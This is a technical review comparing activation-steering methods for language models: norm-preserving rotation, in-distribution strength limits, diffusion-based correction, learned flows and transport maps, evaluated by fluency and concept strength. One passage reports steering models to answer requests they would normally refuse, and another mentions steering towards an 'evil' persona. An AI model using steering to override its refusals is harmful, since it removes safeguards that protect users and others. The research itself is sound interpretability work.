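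To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split a hidden state x into its norm r and its concept score c. With s for the steering direction, scaled to length 1,

r = ‖x‖ and c = (x·s) / r

so c is the cosine between the state and the steering direction. Whatever part of the state is perpendicular to s has a direction of its own, which they call v. Their general formula for a steered state is

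y = βr( γs + √(1 − γ²) v )

where γ is the concept score after steering and β multiplies the norm. With β = 1 the norm stays as it was. A state that starts perpendicular to s turns by 17 degrees to reach γ = 0.3 and by 44 degrees to reach γ = 0.7.

They compared six methods:

| Method | Operation | Keeps the norm | Same concept score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Adds the same αs to every state | No | No |
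| CAA-r | Adds αs, then restores the norm | Yes | No |
| CAA-m | Adds the multiple of s that gives score γ | No | Yes |
| S (spherical) | Rotates each state to score γ | Yes | Yes |
| AS (additive spherical) | Rotates each state by the same angle towards s | Yes | No |
| SN (spherical with norm scaling) | Rotates to score γ, then multiplies the norm by β | No, unless β = 1 | Yes |

CAA-m computes a separate strength for each token,

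α = r( γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

Addition does not change the perpendicular part of the state, so the norm grows by a factor of √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²). For a state that starts at c = 0, the factor is 1.05 at γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. CAA-m and S give a state the same direction, so any difference between their results must come from the norm.

Aparin and Gaintseva steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they steered the residual stream at a single layer, three quarters of the way through. They built mean-difference directions for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment from 256 pairs of texts, using two datasets for sentiment. They measured success at the steering task, accuracy on 300 MMLU questions, and perplexity on 200 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

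Each perplexity figure is the steered model's perplexity divided by the unsteered model's on the same passages. Perplexity on fixed text doesn't measure how fluently the steered model writes, and it can't detect repetition loops in the model's own output.

### Concepts are in the direction

Aparin and Gaintseva first tested whether the norm carries information about the concept. They trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the raw hidden states, on the states scaled to length 1, and on the norms alone. The accuracies of the first two probes ranged from about 58% to 93% and were within one percentage point of each other for every model and dataset. Probes trained on the norms alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance.

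This result was almost inevitable for the Llama and Qwen models, because their norms at the last token of a prompt typically vary by only 6% to 9%, so dividing by the norm is almost the same as dividing by a constant. Gemma-2-9B is the better test because its norms vary by about 53% there, and its probes also worked almost as well without the norm. The result shows only that the norm adds little to detecting a concept such as sentiment. The norm could still affect how later layers work.

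### Changing the norm at a fixed angle

The SN method varies β and leaves the direction alone. These are the mean perplexity ratios, with the average gain on the steering tasks in percentage points:

| Concept score γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (norm kept) | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task gain at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
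| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the state 20% longer than before steering gave the lowest perplexity in every fold and reduced mean perplexity by a factor of 1.8. (The paper counts 70 folds, but its described setup gives 56.) The task gain varied by at most 2.5 points across the values of β. Keeping the norm strictly unchanged was therefore not the safest choice at high steering strength, contrary to common belief.

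Raising the norm undoes little of the damage, though. If an unsteered model has a perplexity of 8 on these passages, steering to γ = 0.7 raises it to about 1,200 with the norm kept and about 670 with the norm raised. Both are too high for the model to be useful for predicting text. Raising the norm removes only about 12% of the extra loss per token that steering causes. Turning the state further, from γ = 0.5 to 0.7, multiplied perplexity by 19.

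The task gain was larger at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0.7, so there is also little reason to steer that hard. Steering at γ = 0.3 already gives most of the available gain, and at that strength perplexity hardly depends on β.

Llama-3.1-70B's text degraded more than the average model's at the same concept score, with a ratio of 453 at γ = 0.7 and the norm preserved. Other studies found that larger models write better text at equal steering strength. The results may differ because the same strength rotates a larger model's hidden states by a smaller angle.

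#### Why a longer state might help

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that the norm sets how much information a state can hold. In their account, a strong steering direction crowds out other information if the norm is fixed, and a larger norm makes room for both. The hypothesis needs some refining, because β scales the steering direction and the rest of the state equally. The steering direction takes up the same share of the state at β = 1.2 as at β = 1, and the next normalisation removes the difference in norm.

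β changes the size of the state relative to the outputs that later layers add. If those layers respond badly to a state whose direction has changed a lot, increasing its norm limits their effect on the result. This would also explain why the best β depends on the strength. At γ = 0.1 the later layers presumably still work well, and reducing their influence makes predictions slightly worse. No one has tested this explanation, but one could do so by leaving the norm unchanged and scaling down the later layers' outputs.

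#### When restoring the norm does nothing

CAA and CAA-r also differ only in norm. CAA-r restores the norm after ordinary addition, which is what most people mean by norm preservation. Aparin and Gaintseva matched the two methods on the mean concept score and found that they behaved almost identically at every strength, so restoring the norm brought no clear benefit.

This is hard to reconcile with the large gap between S and CAA-m, since both comparisons change only the norm. The first token of the text may partly explain this. In Llama and Qwen models, its state has a far larger norm than the others, and attention goes to it by default. Adding a vector of norm 100 turns a state of norm 5,000 by about one degree, so CAA and CAA-r leave the first token's state nearly unchanged. S and CAA-m turn it as far as any other token's state. Without that default target, attention may add large, unhelpful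 outputs, which would make the norm of the other states matter much more. Repeating the experiment with the first token unsteered would test this explanation.

The results for AS give some support to the idea. Both AS and CAA-r keep the norm, but AS turns every state by a similar angle, and its perplexity at high strength was much worse than that of CAA-r. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the gap more generally to how the concept scores are spread over tokens.

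#### Turning the rest of the state

In a smaller experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the concept score fixed and rotated only v, the part of the direction that steering is meant to leave unchanged. A rotation of 0.2 radians (11 degrees) raised perplexity by about 22%. Rotating towards random directions raised perplexity the least, while rotating towards the directions in which natural states vary most raised it by 32% to 43%.

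Shifts along high-variance directions are the least abnormal by Mahalanobis distance, so these rotations should have done the least damage if abnormality alone caused it. A simpler explanation is that high-variance directions carry much of the model's information about the text, and rotating the state overwrites it. The evidence is thin because it covers only two model-and-dataset combinations for the high-variance directions and two for the random ones.

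### Rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, report much better results for rotation. Their method picks a plane in hidden-state space, spanned by the steering direction b₁ and a second direction b₂ that captures how the steering direction varies from layer to layer. With Ph for the part of the state h that lies in this plane,

h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖( cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂ )

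The angle θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees. An adaptive version rotates only states that already lean towards b₁.

The experiments covered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the adaptive version, most benchmark scores stayed near the unsteered model's at all rotation angles, although Qwen2.5-3B did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. Each benchmark had only 100 questions. Without the adaptive version, the 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, even though rotation preserves the norm.

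The formula turns only the part of the state inside the plane. If that part has length 20 in a state of length 100, even a half-turn in the plane turns the whole state by only 23 degrees, and the concept score cannot exceed 0.2. Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalised copies of the state that go into attention and the MLPs, and the residual stream carries the earlier layers' information forward unrotated.

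Their appendix has a comparison that helps explain the disagreement with Aparin and Gaintseva. They replaced the fixed plane with one that contains the steering direction and the state itself, which is the plane that S uses. The whole state now turns, and at θ = 0 every steered state points along b₁, with nothing left of the text. These are the highest perplexities over all angles, for text that the steered models wrote and the unsteered models scored:

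| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane containing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

Both rotations keep the norm, so the norm can't account for the difference. Benchmark scores also fell under rotation in the second plane, except near 90 degrees, where the concept score is close to zero. Vu and Nguyen think the second plane overlaps with unrelated features. Rotating a larger part of the state would have the same effect, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

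### A proof about norms that fails

Dang and Ngo blame the incoherent text in small models on the norm. They argue that the formula for Angular Steering fails to preserve it, and their proof shows that the formula changes a state even at θ = 0. But a vector can change without changing length. The formula removes Ph and puts back a vector of the same length in the same plane, and the part outside the plane stays as it was. By Pythagoras,

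‖h′‖² = ‖h − Ph‖² + ‖Ph‖² = ‖h‖²

so the norm is preserved exactly, apart from rounding.

The paper's own method, Selective Steering, produced more coherent text in several small models. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of repeated four-token sequences, averaged over all angles, fell from 82% to 2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 10% with both methods. Selective Steering rotates each state by a fixed angle, whereas the other method rotates it to a fixed angle. Selective Steering also steers only the layers where the two groups of training texts project onto the steering direction with opposite signs. Steering fewer layers probably caused the improvement.

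Another weakness of the comparison is that its baselines may not be independent. For several models, Dang and Ngo list identical benchmark scores, to the last digit, for Angular Steering and plain addition. They also report that Gemma-2-9B scored zero on every benchmark under non-adaptive Angular Steering, whereas Vu and Nguyen describe models of 7 billion parameters and up as coherent at all angles.

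### Three safeguards at once

*A Coin Flip Per Token* gives the most favourable figures for norm restoration, but it never tests it alone. After adding the steering vector, the method first rescales the steered state h′ to the norm of the original h:

h′ ← h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

It then clamps the projection p = h′·s to a range between a minimum and a maximum:

h′ ← h′ + ( clamp(p) − p )s

The third safeguard is a repetition penalty, which changes token selection but not the hidden states. On part of the toxicity task in Gemma-2 2B, using all three safeguards reduced the perplexity of the generated text from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third.

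The repetition penalty is designed to reduce repetition, so it could account for much of the fall. According to the paper, the safeguards leave the steering effect intact, but the clamp limits how far a state can move along s. Suppose a state of length 100, perpendicular to s, receives a push of 60 along s. Rescaling it to length 100 leaves a projection of 51, which a clamp at 40 reduces to 40. The final norm is about 95, so clamping after rescaling also partly undoes the norm restoration. Weaker steering would by itself improve fluency. CAA-r differed little from CAA, so the norm probably accounts for only a small share of the improvement.

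### Do the results conflict?

These experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they turned different parts of the state by different amounts:

| Experiment | What turns | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and Gaintseva, S | The whole state | Residual stream, one layer | Perplexity of fixed text up 1.7 times at γ = 0.3 and 152 times at 0.7 |
| Vu and Nguyen, fixed plane | The part inside the plane | Inputs to every attention step and MLP | Most benchmark scores kept |
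| Vu and Nguyen, plane containing the state | The whole state | Inputs to every attention step and MLP | Perplexity of generated text peaks at 13 to 62 |
| *A Coin Flip Per Token* | The whole state, up to a clamp | One layer | Perplexity of generated text falls from 82 to 30 with all safeguards |

In both studies that tried it, rotating the whole hidden state by a large angle did serious damage even when the norm was kept, but small or partial rotations mostly did not. The studies' metrics can't be compared directly, because low perplexity on generated text may come from repetition. For rotations in the plane containing the state, the lowest perplexities were only 1.2 to 1.6. The results also depend on the model family, particularly for Gemma, whose norms vary widely. No study repeated the same rotation at several layers with the norm both kept and raised, so we don't know how the best norm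 depends on the layer.

The result for S also shouldn't count against every method with a similar name. The original Spherical Steering, by You, Deng and Chen, has a gate. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the method rotates a state only when it points far enough towards the opposite of the target. Aparin and Gaintseva removed the gate and brought every token to the same score. A gate leaves many tokens unchanged, which may by itself protect fluency. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the gate complicated its comparison of steering directions, and did not run an ungated version.

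### Norm as a sign of being out of distribution

In the norms that Aparin and Gaintseva recorded for generated tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation is 11% of the mean. Steering that makes a state of average norm 20% longer therefore puts it 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while steering that preserves the norm leaves it at the mean. At γ = 0.7, a norm check would rate β = 1 as closer to normal, although β = 1 had the higher perplexity. At γ = 0.1, it would give the longer state the same score of 1.8, although perplexity was only 12% above normal.

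The choice of reference sample can make the check even weaker. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens in the same model, the very large norms of the first tokens' hidden states raised the standard deviation of the norm to 479% of the mean. A state's norm would then have to be more than ten times the mean to lie two standard deviations above it.

An extreme norm, compared with natural states from the same layer and kind of position, is good evidence that a state is out of distribution, but a normal one is hardly any evidence that the state is natural. The concept score c would be more informative for steering because it measures the change in direction, which caused most of the damage here, but it also has to be compared with its range in natural states. If states pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, c would have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and even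 γ = 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from the mean. Real states favour some directions heavily, so the true spread along s may be much larger. Aparin and Gaintseva don't report this spread, which is needed to determine the angle at which a steered state leaves the natural distribution.

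## Returning steered hidden states to the natural distribution

As steering gets stronger, hidden states move away from natural ones and the text gets worse, but many other things change at the same time. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 allow a more direct test. They steer towards a concept while keeping the altered state near natural ones or moving it back there. If the text becomes fluent again while the concept stays equally strong, the distribution shift was probably causing some of the decline. The concept has to stay equally strong because the easiest way to bring a state closer to natural ones is to steer less, which would improve fluency whether or not the shift was harmful.

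### The largest strength within a cutoff

In-Distribution Steering (IDS), the method of Vogels and colleagues, chooses a new strength for every token at every steered layer. It compares the steered state with a reference sample of prompts that already show the target behaviour. The cutoff ε is the 95th percentile of the Mahalanobis distances in that sample, and the method takes the largest α with

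D(h + αv) ≤ ε

Finding it takes only school algebra. Apply PCA, measure positions from the mean of the reference sample, and rescale the directions so that Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary length. Write u for the state h and w for the vector v after these steps. Then D² = ‖u + αw‖², and setting this equal to ε² gives a quadratic equation whose larger root is

α = ( −u·w + √( (u·w)² − ‖w‖²(‖u‖² − ε²) ) ) / ‖w‖²

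With u = (−4, 1), w = (2, 0) and ε = 3, the strength is 3.41, and the steered state lands at (2.83, 1), a distance of 3 from the mean. A strength of 2 would have brought it closest to the mean, so IDS moves the state through the middle of the target sample to its far edge. If earlier layers have already pushed a state too far, say to u = (5, 0), the formula gives α = −1, which moves it back.

Some states can't reach the target region by moving along v. From u = (−4, 4), the closest possible distance is 4. The expression under the root is then negative, so the method uses α = −u·w/‖w‖² = 2, which minimises the distance. The steered state is still out of distribution by the method's own cutoff. The distance also only covers the PCA directions, which carried just 40% of the variance in the experiments. Finally, IDS puts steered tokens at the 95th percentile whenever it can. Only one natural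 token in twenty lies that far out, so the steered tokens are unusual as a group, although a single state at that distance is not.

### IDS against MERA and fixed strength

Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary difference-of-means steering at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which also adapts the strength:

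α = max( 0, (λ − v·h) / ‖v‖² )

This raises v·h to the threshold λ wherever it is lower and otherwise leaves the state alone. Vogels and colleagues calibrated λ on a dataset of spam text messages and used the same value for other behaviours. That puts MERA at a disadvantage, because the scale of v·h depends on the vector. With λ = 200, the state's projection onto v must reach 20 units if v has length 10, but 40 if v has length 5.

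One test steered the models to answer requests they would normally refuse. The control score is the share of failing answers that steering corrects. If steering makes matters worse, the score is minus the share of good answers it spoils. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Control score | Perplexity | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.92 | 7.85 | 0.12 |
| MERA | 0.01 | 18.10 | 0.28 |
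| Fixed strength 1 | 0.93 | 6.86 | 0.08 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.69 | 8.15 | not given |

MERA's text collapsed, unlike IDS's. But a fixed strength of 1 gave the same control as IDS with lower perplexity. Across all six models on this task, it had lower perplexity than IDS, and in three of them it also had better control. So the cutoff wasn't necessary for fluent text here.

This doesn't count against the distribution-shift explanation, though. With a difference-of-means vector, a strength of 1 moves the average failing state to the mean of the target sample. The fixed-strength baseline may therefore have kept states closer to the centre of the natural distribution than IDS, which steers them to the edge.

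The comparison with a fixed strength of 1.5 favors IDS more. The average strengths in the table apparently include layers without steering, since a fixed strength of 1 averages only 0.08. If so, a fixed strength of 1.5 would average about 0.12, the same as IDS. At this average, IDS had clearly better control and slightly lower perplexity, so it seems to have distributed the steering better across layers and tokens.

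IDS did better still on another task, preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. In Llama-3.2-1B, it had a control score of 0.72, against 0.17 for either fixed strength, at nearly the same perplexity (4.10 against 4.13 and 4.11). A fixed strength of 3 might have done as well, but Vogels and colleagues didn't go above 1.5. MERA scored 0.69 there with a perplexity of only 3.70, so its failure on refusals is not typical of the method.

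#### Is average strength the cause?

Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's collapse to its larger average strength, but their figures for Gemma-2-2B make this doubtful. MERA's average strength was 0.28 on both the refusal and reward tasks, but its perplexity was 18.10 on the refusal task and 3.92 on the reward task. IDS had a higher average strength on the reward task (0.33) than MERA had on any task, and its perplexity there was 3.98.

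Mahalanobis distance depends on both the vector's length and how much natural states vary in its direction, so it might predict the collapse even though average strength doesn't. Vogels and colleagues could have checked this by computing the distances of the states that MERA and fixed-strength steering produced, but they reported strengths and not distances.

They also tested how the cutoff affects IDS. A looser cutoff slightly improved control, but they didn't plot perplexity. Plotting fluency against the cutoff would have been close to a direct test of the distribution-shift explanation.

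The collapse also seems to depend on the length of the text. On multiple-choice refusal questions, which need only one token, MERA and IDS both corrected every failing answer in Gemma-2-2B. Vogels and colleagues suggest that repeated strong changes push states out of distribution over many tokens. However, the two refusal tests differed in their prompts as well as in length.

#### Steering only where it is needed

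*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) points to another weakness of MERA, which is that it leaves text alone only if the text shows the target behaviour. If the target is a narrow set of refusal phrases, ordinary text lacks them, so MERA may steer nearly every token.

Their own method adds a gate g between 0 and 1 to any steering method T:

h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

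A small classifier at each layer sets the gate g. It is trained to separate unwanted text from neutral text, so g is near 1 for a toxic passage and near 0 for a recipe. The reported trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving performance improves for several steering methods. But the gate leaves many states almost unchanged, so the gain could come from less steering overall. The classifier also detects only whether a token needs steering and doesn't measure whether the resulting state is natural. At g = 0.5, the new state is halfway between the original and steered states and may be unlike any natural state.

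### Adding noise and removing it again

Luo and colleagues let steering push a hidden state out of the natural distribution, then correct it with the diffusion model they trained on natural states from one middle layer. They first rescale each coordinate of the steered state using its mean and standard deviation over natural states. They then mix the state half and half with random noise, remove the noise with the diffusion model in about 20 steps, and undo the rescaling. Image editors use the same procedure to make unrealistic pictures plausible. Adding more noise allows a bigger correction but destroys more of the original state.

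For Gaussian natural states, one can calculate how much. Suppose they have variance q along some direction after the rescaling. An exact diffusion model would multiply a shift along that direction by √(q/(q + 1)), and random values would replace a share 1/(q + 1) of the natural variation:

| Variance q | Share of the shift that remains | A shift of 10 standard deviations becomes | Natural variation replaced |
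|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% | 8.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 71% | 7.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.0 | 99% |

The correction removes most of a shift along directions in which natural states hardly vary. Along other directions, it leaves most of the shift in place, even when the shift is ten standard deviations. "Projecting back onto the manifold" therefore overstates the correction under this Gaussian model. A real diffusion model isn't limited to Gaussian distributions and may correct more.

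The last column shows how much information is lost. Along low-variance directions, almost everything specific to the token disappears, and some of it may matter for predicting the next word. To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues noised and denoised natural states without steering them. The model's average loss per token rose by 0.051 in Llama-8B and by 0.086 in its instruction-tuned version, raising perplexity by about 5% and 9%. Later layers evidently use little of the missing detail. Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions did worse, raising the loss by 0.198 and 0.222. Luo and colleagues suggest that conditioning the diffusion model on the clean state, rather than on a noised version of it, could preserve more information.

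#### Equal fluency, stronger concept

A correction that shrinks the steering shift also weakens the concept, so fluency may improve only because the steering is weaker. To test for this, Luo and colleagues steered at many strengths and plotted concept scores against fluency scores, with and without the correction. Reducing the steering strength only moves a point along the uncorrected curve, so it can't explain a point beyond that curve.

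They tried 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features in Llama-8B, with strengths from 0.2 to 2 times the average norm of a natural state. They also steered the instruction-tuned version towards three personas. In both experiments, the corrected curve lay further out, with higher concept scores at the same fluency. A difference-of-means vector for sentiment gave the same result. They chose pairs of strengths with equal or similar fluency to show example texts:

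| Steered towards | Strength without correction | Strength with correction | Fluency without and with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 and 2.6 (average negative log-likelihood, lower is better) |
| Autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 out of 2 |
| "Evil" persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 and 34 out of 100 |

The correction allowed steering for sentiment and the persona to be a third to a half stronger at the same fluency, but the difference in strength was small for autoencoder features. Fluency was still low, at 34 out of 100 for the persona, so the correction leaves much of the damage from steering at these strengths.

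The sentiment examples suggest that the correction may help more than the matched scores indicate. Given the opening "as a young child," the uncorrected model kept repeating "I was a very good student", while the corrected model wrote a readable sentence about a story. Both settings have the same fluency score because repetition raises a likelihood score. However, Luo and colleagues chose these examples, and the sentiment texts had at most 20 new tokens, which is too few to show whether the correction prevents a slow collapse.

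#### Better models of the distribution

Luo and colleagues also compared diffusion models of different quality. For Llama-1B, they trained four diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and saved checkpoints during training. They used the same noising and denoising procedure with all of them. With more training compute, the diffusion models predicted noise better, and the steered texts scored higher for both positive sentiment and fluency. These scores are averages over steering vectors at least as long as an average natural state, where the correction helped most. Since the weaker diffusion models also added and removed noise, that procedure alone can't explain the whole improvement.

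A better diffusion model could make text more fluent by bringing steered states closer to the natural distribution. It also preserves more of the original state, which could raise fluency by itself. Luo and colleagues report Fréchet distances from natural states for samples generated from pure noise and for autoencoder reconstructions, but not for steered states before and after correction. Distances for the steered states would help to separate the two explanations.

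### Steering along a fitted curve

If natural states lie along a curve, one can steer along that curve instead of leaving it and coming back. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Shape of Beliefs*, using a task with a known correct answer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When σ was fixed at 100 and μ varied from 300 to 700, the hidden states formed a smooth curve.

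They then steered last-layer states for μ = 300 towards μ = 500. The straight-line method added half the difference between the mean states for μ = 700 and μ = 300. This moved the predicted mean in the right direction but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Steering along a smooth curve through the natural mean states kept the standard deviation near 100. A related method based on linear classifiers also preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

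This test measures the probabilities of the next number, not fluency. A wider distribution doesn't make the text incoherent, since every number from 0 to 999 is a valid continuation. The test changed the hidden state at the last layer, so it couldn't show how later layers handle an unnatural state.

The curvature of the path doesn't fully explain the widening. Apart from the final normalisation, logits depend linearly on the last hidden state, so the midpoint of two states has the average of their logits. For perfect normal distributions with means 300 and 700, averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives

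−½·[ (x − 300)² + (x − 700)² ] / (2σ²) = −(x − 500)² / (2σ²) + constant

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same σ. In an ideal model, the straight line would therefore have worked. The real model probably gives numbers far from the mean too much probability, and averaging two distributions with such tails makes the middle one wider.

A wide distribution may also be natural for this model. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list from μ = 300 to μ = 700 halfway through, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The straight-line states may lie off the path for σ = 100 but close to states that the model itself produces when the evidence is mixed. Comparing them with states from lists whose mean switches partway through would show whether this is so.

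### Flows trained to produce good text

A flow moves a state in several small steps, and the direction of each step can depend on where the state is. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network v to supply these directions from a description of the concept c:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N)·v(h_k, kT/N, c)

N is the number of steps, usually 3, and the flow time T replaces steering strength. The network was trained on 16,000 concepts by adjusting it until a frozen Gemma-2 model assigned high probability to texts that show the concept. This training does not reward states that look natural.

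The flow's combined score on AxBench concepts it had not seen in training was 1.015 out of 2 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. In the 9B model, the flow was only slightly ahead, at 1.113 compared with 1.091. Difference-of-means steering needs example texts for each concept, so it has no score for unseen ones. On concepts from the training set in the 2B model, difference-of-means steering scored 0.178, even though AxBench tunes its strength for each concept, and the flow scored 1.025.

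The paths of the steered states bend. In a ten-step version, early and late steps pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. The total shift also varied between tokens, with an average similarity of 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. Jin and colleagues didn't compare the paths with natural states, so the bending doesn't show that they follow the activation manifold. Most of the improvement doesn't require a curved path. A network trained to make a single step still scored 0.837 on unseen concepts, far more than difference-of-means steering scored on concepts for which it had examples.

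One of their ablations bears directly on whether a strong concept ruins the text by itself. During training, an extra term, the diversity loss, discourages the network from moving states in the same direction for every concept. At T = 4, twice the longest flow time used in training, networks with and without this term gave very different results:

| Network at T = 4 | Concept score | Fluency score |
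|---|---|---|
| With the diversity loss | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Without it | below about 1.05 | about 0.2 |

The texts with more of the concept were also much more fluent, so too much of the concept can't have ruined the others. A fluency of 0.85 isn't necessarily bad on this scale, because the judge gave unsteered Gemma-2-2B only 1 out of 2 in several published examples. The cause of the damage is less clear. Without the extra term, the network may push states further from natural ones or in a direction that has little to do with the concept.

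#### Moving back and forth under two descriptions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the idea of a natural distribution in *UniSteer*. They trained a flow that turns random noise into hidden states of texts that fit a given description. To steer, they run the flow part of the way backwards using a description of the current text, then forwards again using the target description, without adding random noise. If both descriptions were the same, an exact flow would return the original state, so the method should lose less information than the correction by Luo and colleagues.

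In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the flow method raised the average persona score from 4.10 to 77.67 out of 100, while ordinary difference-of-means steering reached 28.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 81.75 and 80.67. On ten AxBench concepts, the flow method scored 0.74 in the 1.5B model and 0.68 in the 7B model, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 for difference-of-means steering. In Llama-3.2-1B, a trained low-rank method scored higher than the flow method, 0.42 to 0.36.

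The persona scores are weak evidence of fluency, because Shi and colleagues averaged them only over texts with a coherence rating above 40. If 90 of 100 texts were gibberish and the other 10 strongly expressed the persona, the method would still get a high score. The share of texts that passed the threshold would measure fluency better than the average persona score. Shi and colleagues also say they haven't tested long texts or multi-turn conversations.

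### Transport maps

Transport maps are the most literal attempt to give steered states a natural distribution. A linear map of this kind rescales and shifts every coordinate,

f(h) = w⊙h + b

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The fit chooses w and b so that the states of ordinary texts get about the same mean and spread, in each coordinate, as the states of texts about the concept. The steered state is h + λ(f(h) − h), where λ is now the steering strength.

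Suppose a coordinate has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in ordinary text, and mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5 in text about the concept. The map is then f(h) = 0.5h + 4, and a value of 3 becomes 5.5. Each value is one standard deviation above the mean of its own distribution. At λ = 3, the same value becomes 10.5, which is 11 standard deviations above the target mean. The map therefore keeps single coordinates natural only up to λ = 1. Even at λ = 1, it doesn't control how coordinates occur together, so their combination may still be unnatural.

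Jin and colleagues reran one such method, Linear AcT, with 72 texts of each kind per concept and the best of 11 strengths from 0.2 to 4. Its combined AxBench scores were low:

| Steered layers | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| All layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.322 |

In Jin and colleagues' rerun of Linear AcT, the map did worse at one layer than adding a vector, and its text collapsed at higher strengths. Macocco and colleagues also found that vector addition balanced concept and fluency better than Linear AcT. Matching the distribution one coordinate at a time therefore doesn't seem to prevent damage to the text. However, the rerun may understate how well the method works, because Jin and colleagues fitted the map to averages over all tokens of a response, and the states of single tokens vary much more than such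 averages. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe a later method, LinEAS, which trains the maps of all layers together so that each accounts for the changes made at earlier layers.

### Other reasons why a correction might help

The studies differ in what they held equal and in what they measured:

| Method | Is the concept equally strong? | Comparison of steered states with natural ones | Measure of text quality |
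|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | Only in some comparisons with fixed strength | The cutoff, for IDS alone | Perplexity |
| Diffusion correction | Yes, through curves over many strengths | None reported | Judge and likelihood |
| Fitted curve | Yes, through the mean of the prediction | The curve runs through natural averages | None |
| Flow of Jin and colleagues | No, but they report a range of flow times | None reported | Judge |
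| Flow of Shi and colleagues | No | None in the main results | Coherence threshold and combined score |

Luo and colleagues' curves are the best evidence that a correction does more than weaken the concept. In the other studies, weaker or better-placed steering could still explain at least part of the gain.

Another possible explanation is that text with too much of a concept reads badly however the model came to write it. The flow networks at T = 4 count against this as a general explanation, as do the prompted and fine-tuned models that Macocco and colleagues tested, which mentioned the concept more often than steered models and stayed more fluent. The explanation may still hold for awkward concepts. One published AxBench example pairs a request for advice on a wooden table with the concept of number formatting, and it is hard to imagine a fluent answer that features both prominently.

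The steering vector may also disturb unrelated features, which is harder to rule out. A difference of means also contains accidental differences between the two sets of texts, such as their length or punctuation. A correction could remove these and leave the concept. By the Gaussian calculation above, a stray part of the vector along a direction with variance 0.01 shrinks to a tenth, while a concept along a direction with variance 4 keeps 89% of its strength. The text would then improve because the model no longer receives false information about punctuation, and the distance from natural states might accompany the damage without causing it. A researcher could test this by computing a cleaner vector from many more texts and choosing its strength so that the steered states have the same Mahalanobis distance as before. If the text still improved, stray features would account for some of the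 damage.

The existing evidence lacks a sham correction as a control. To add one, a researcher could steer a model strongly enough to spoil its text, then correct each hidden state with a diffusion model. In a second version, the researcher would move each state just as far and leave it with the same projection onto the steering vector, but in a direction that doesn't bring it closer to natural states. A judge would confirm that both versions express the concept equally. If only the real correction restored fluency, there would be much stronger evidence that distance from natural states causes the damage. The sham would also have to preserve as much information about the text as the real correction does, which is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The researcher could check this by having both versions of the model predict a fixed, well-written passage about the concept, so that repetition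 in the model's own output can't add to the damage.
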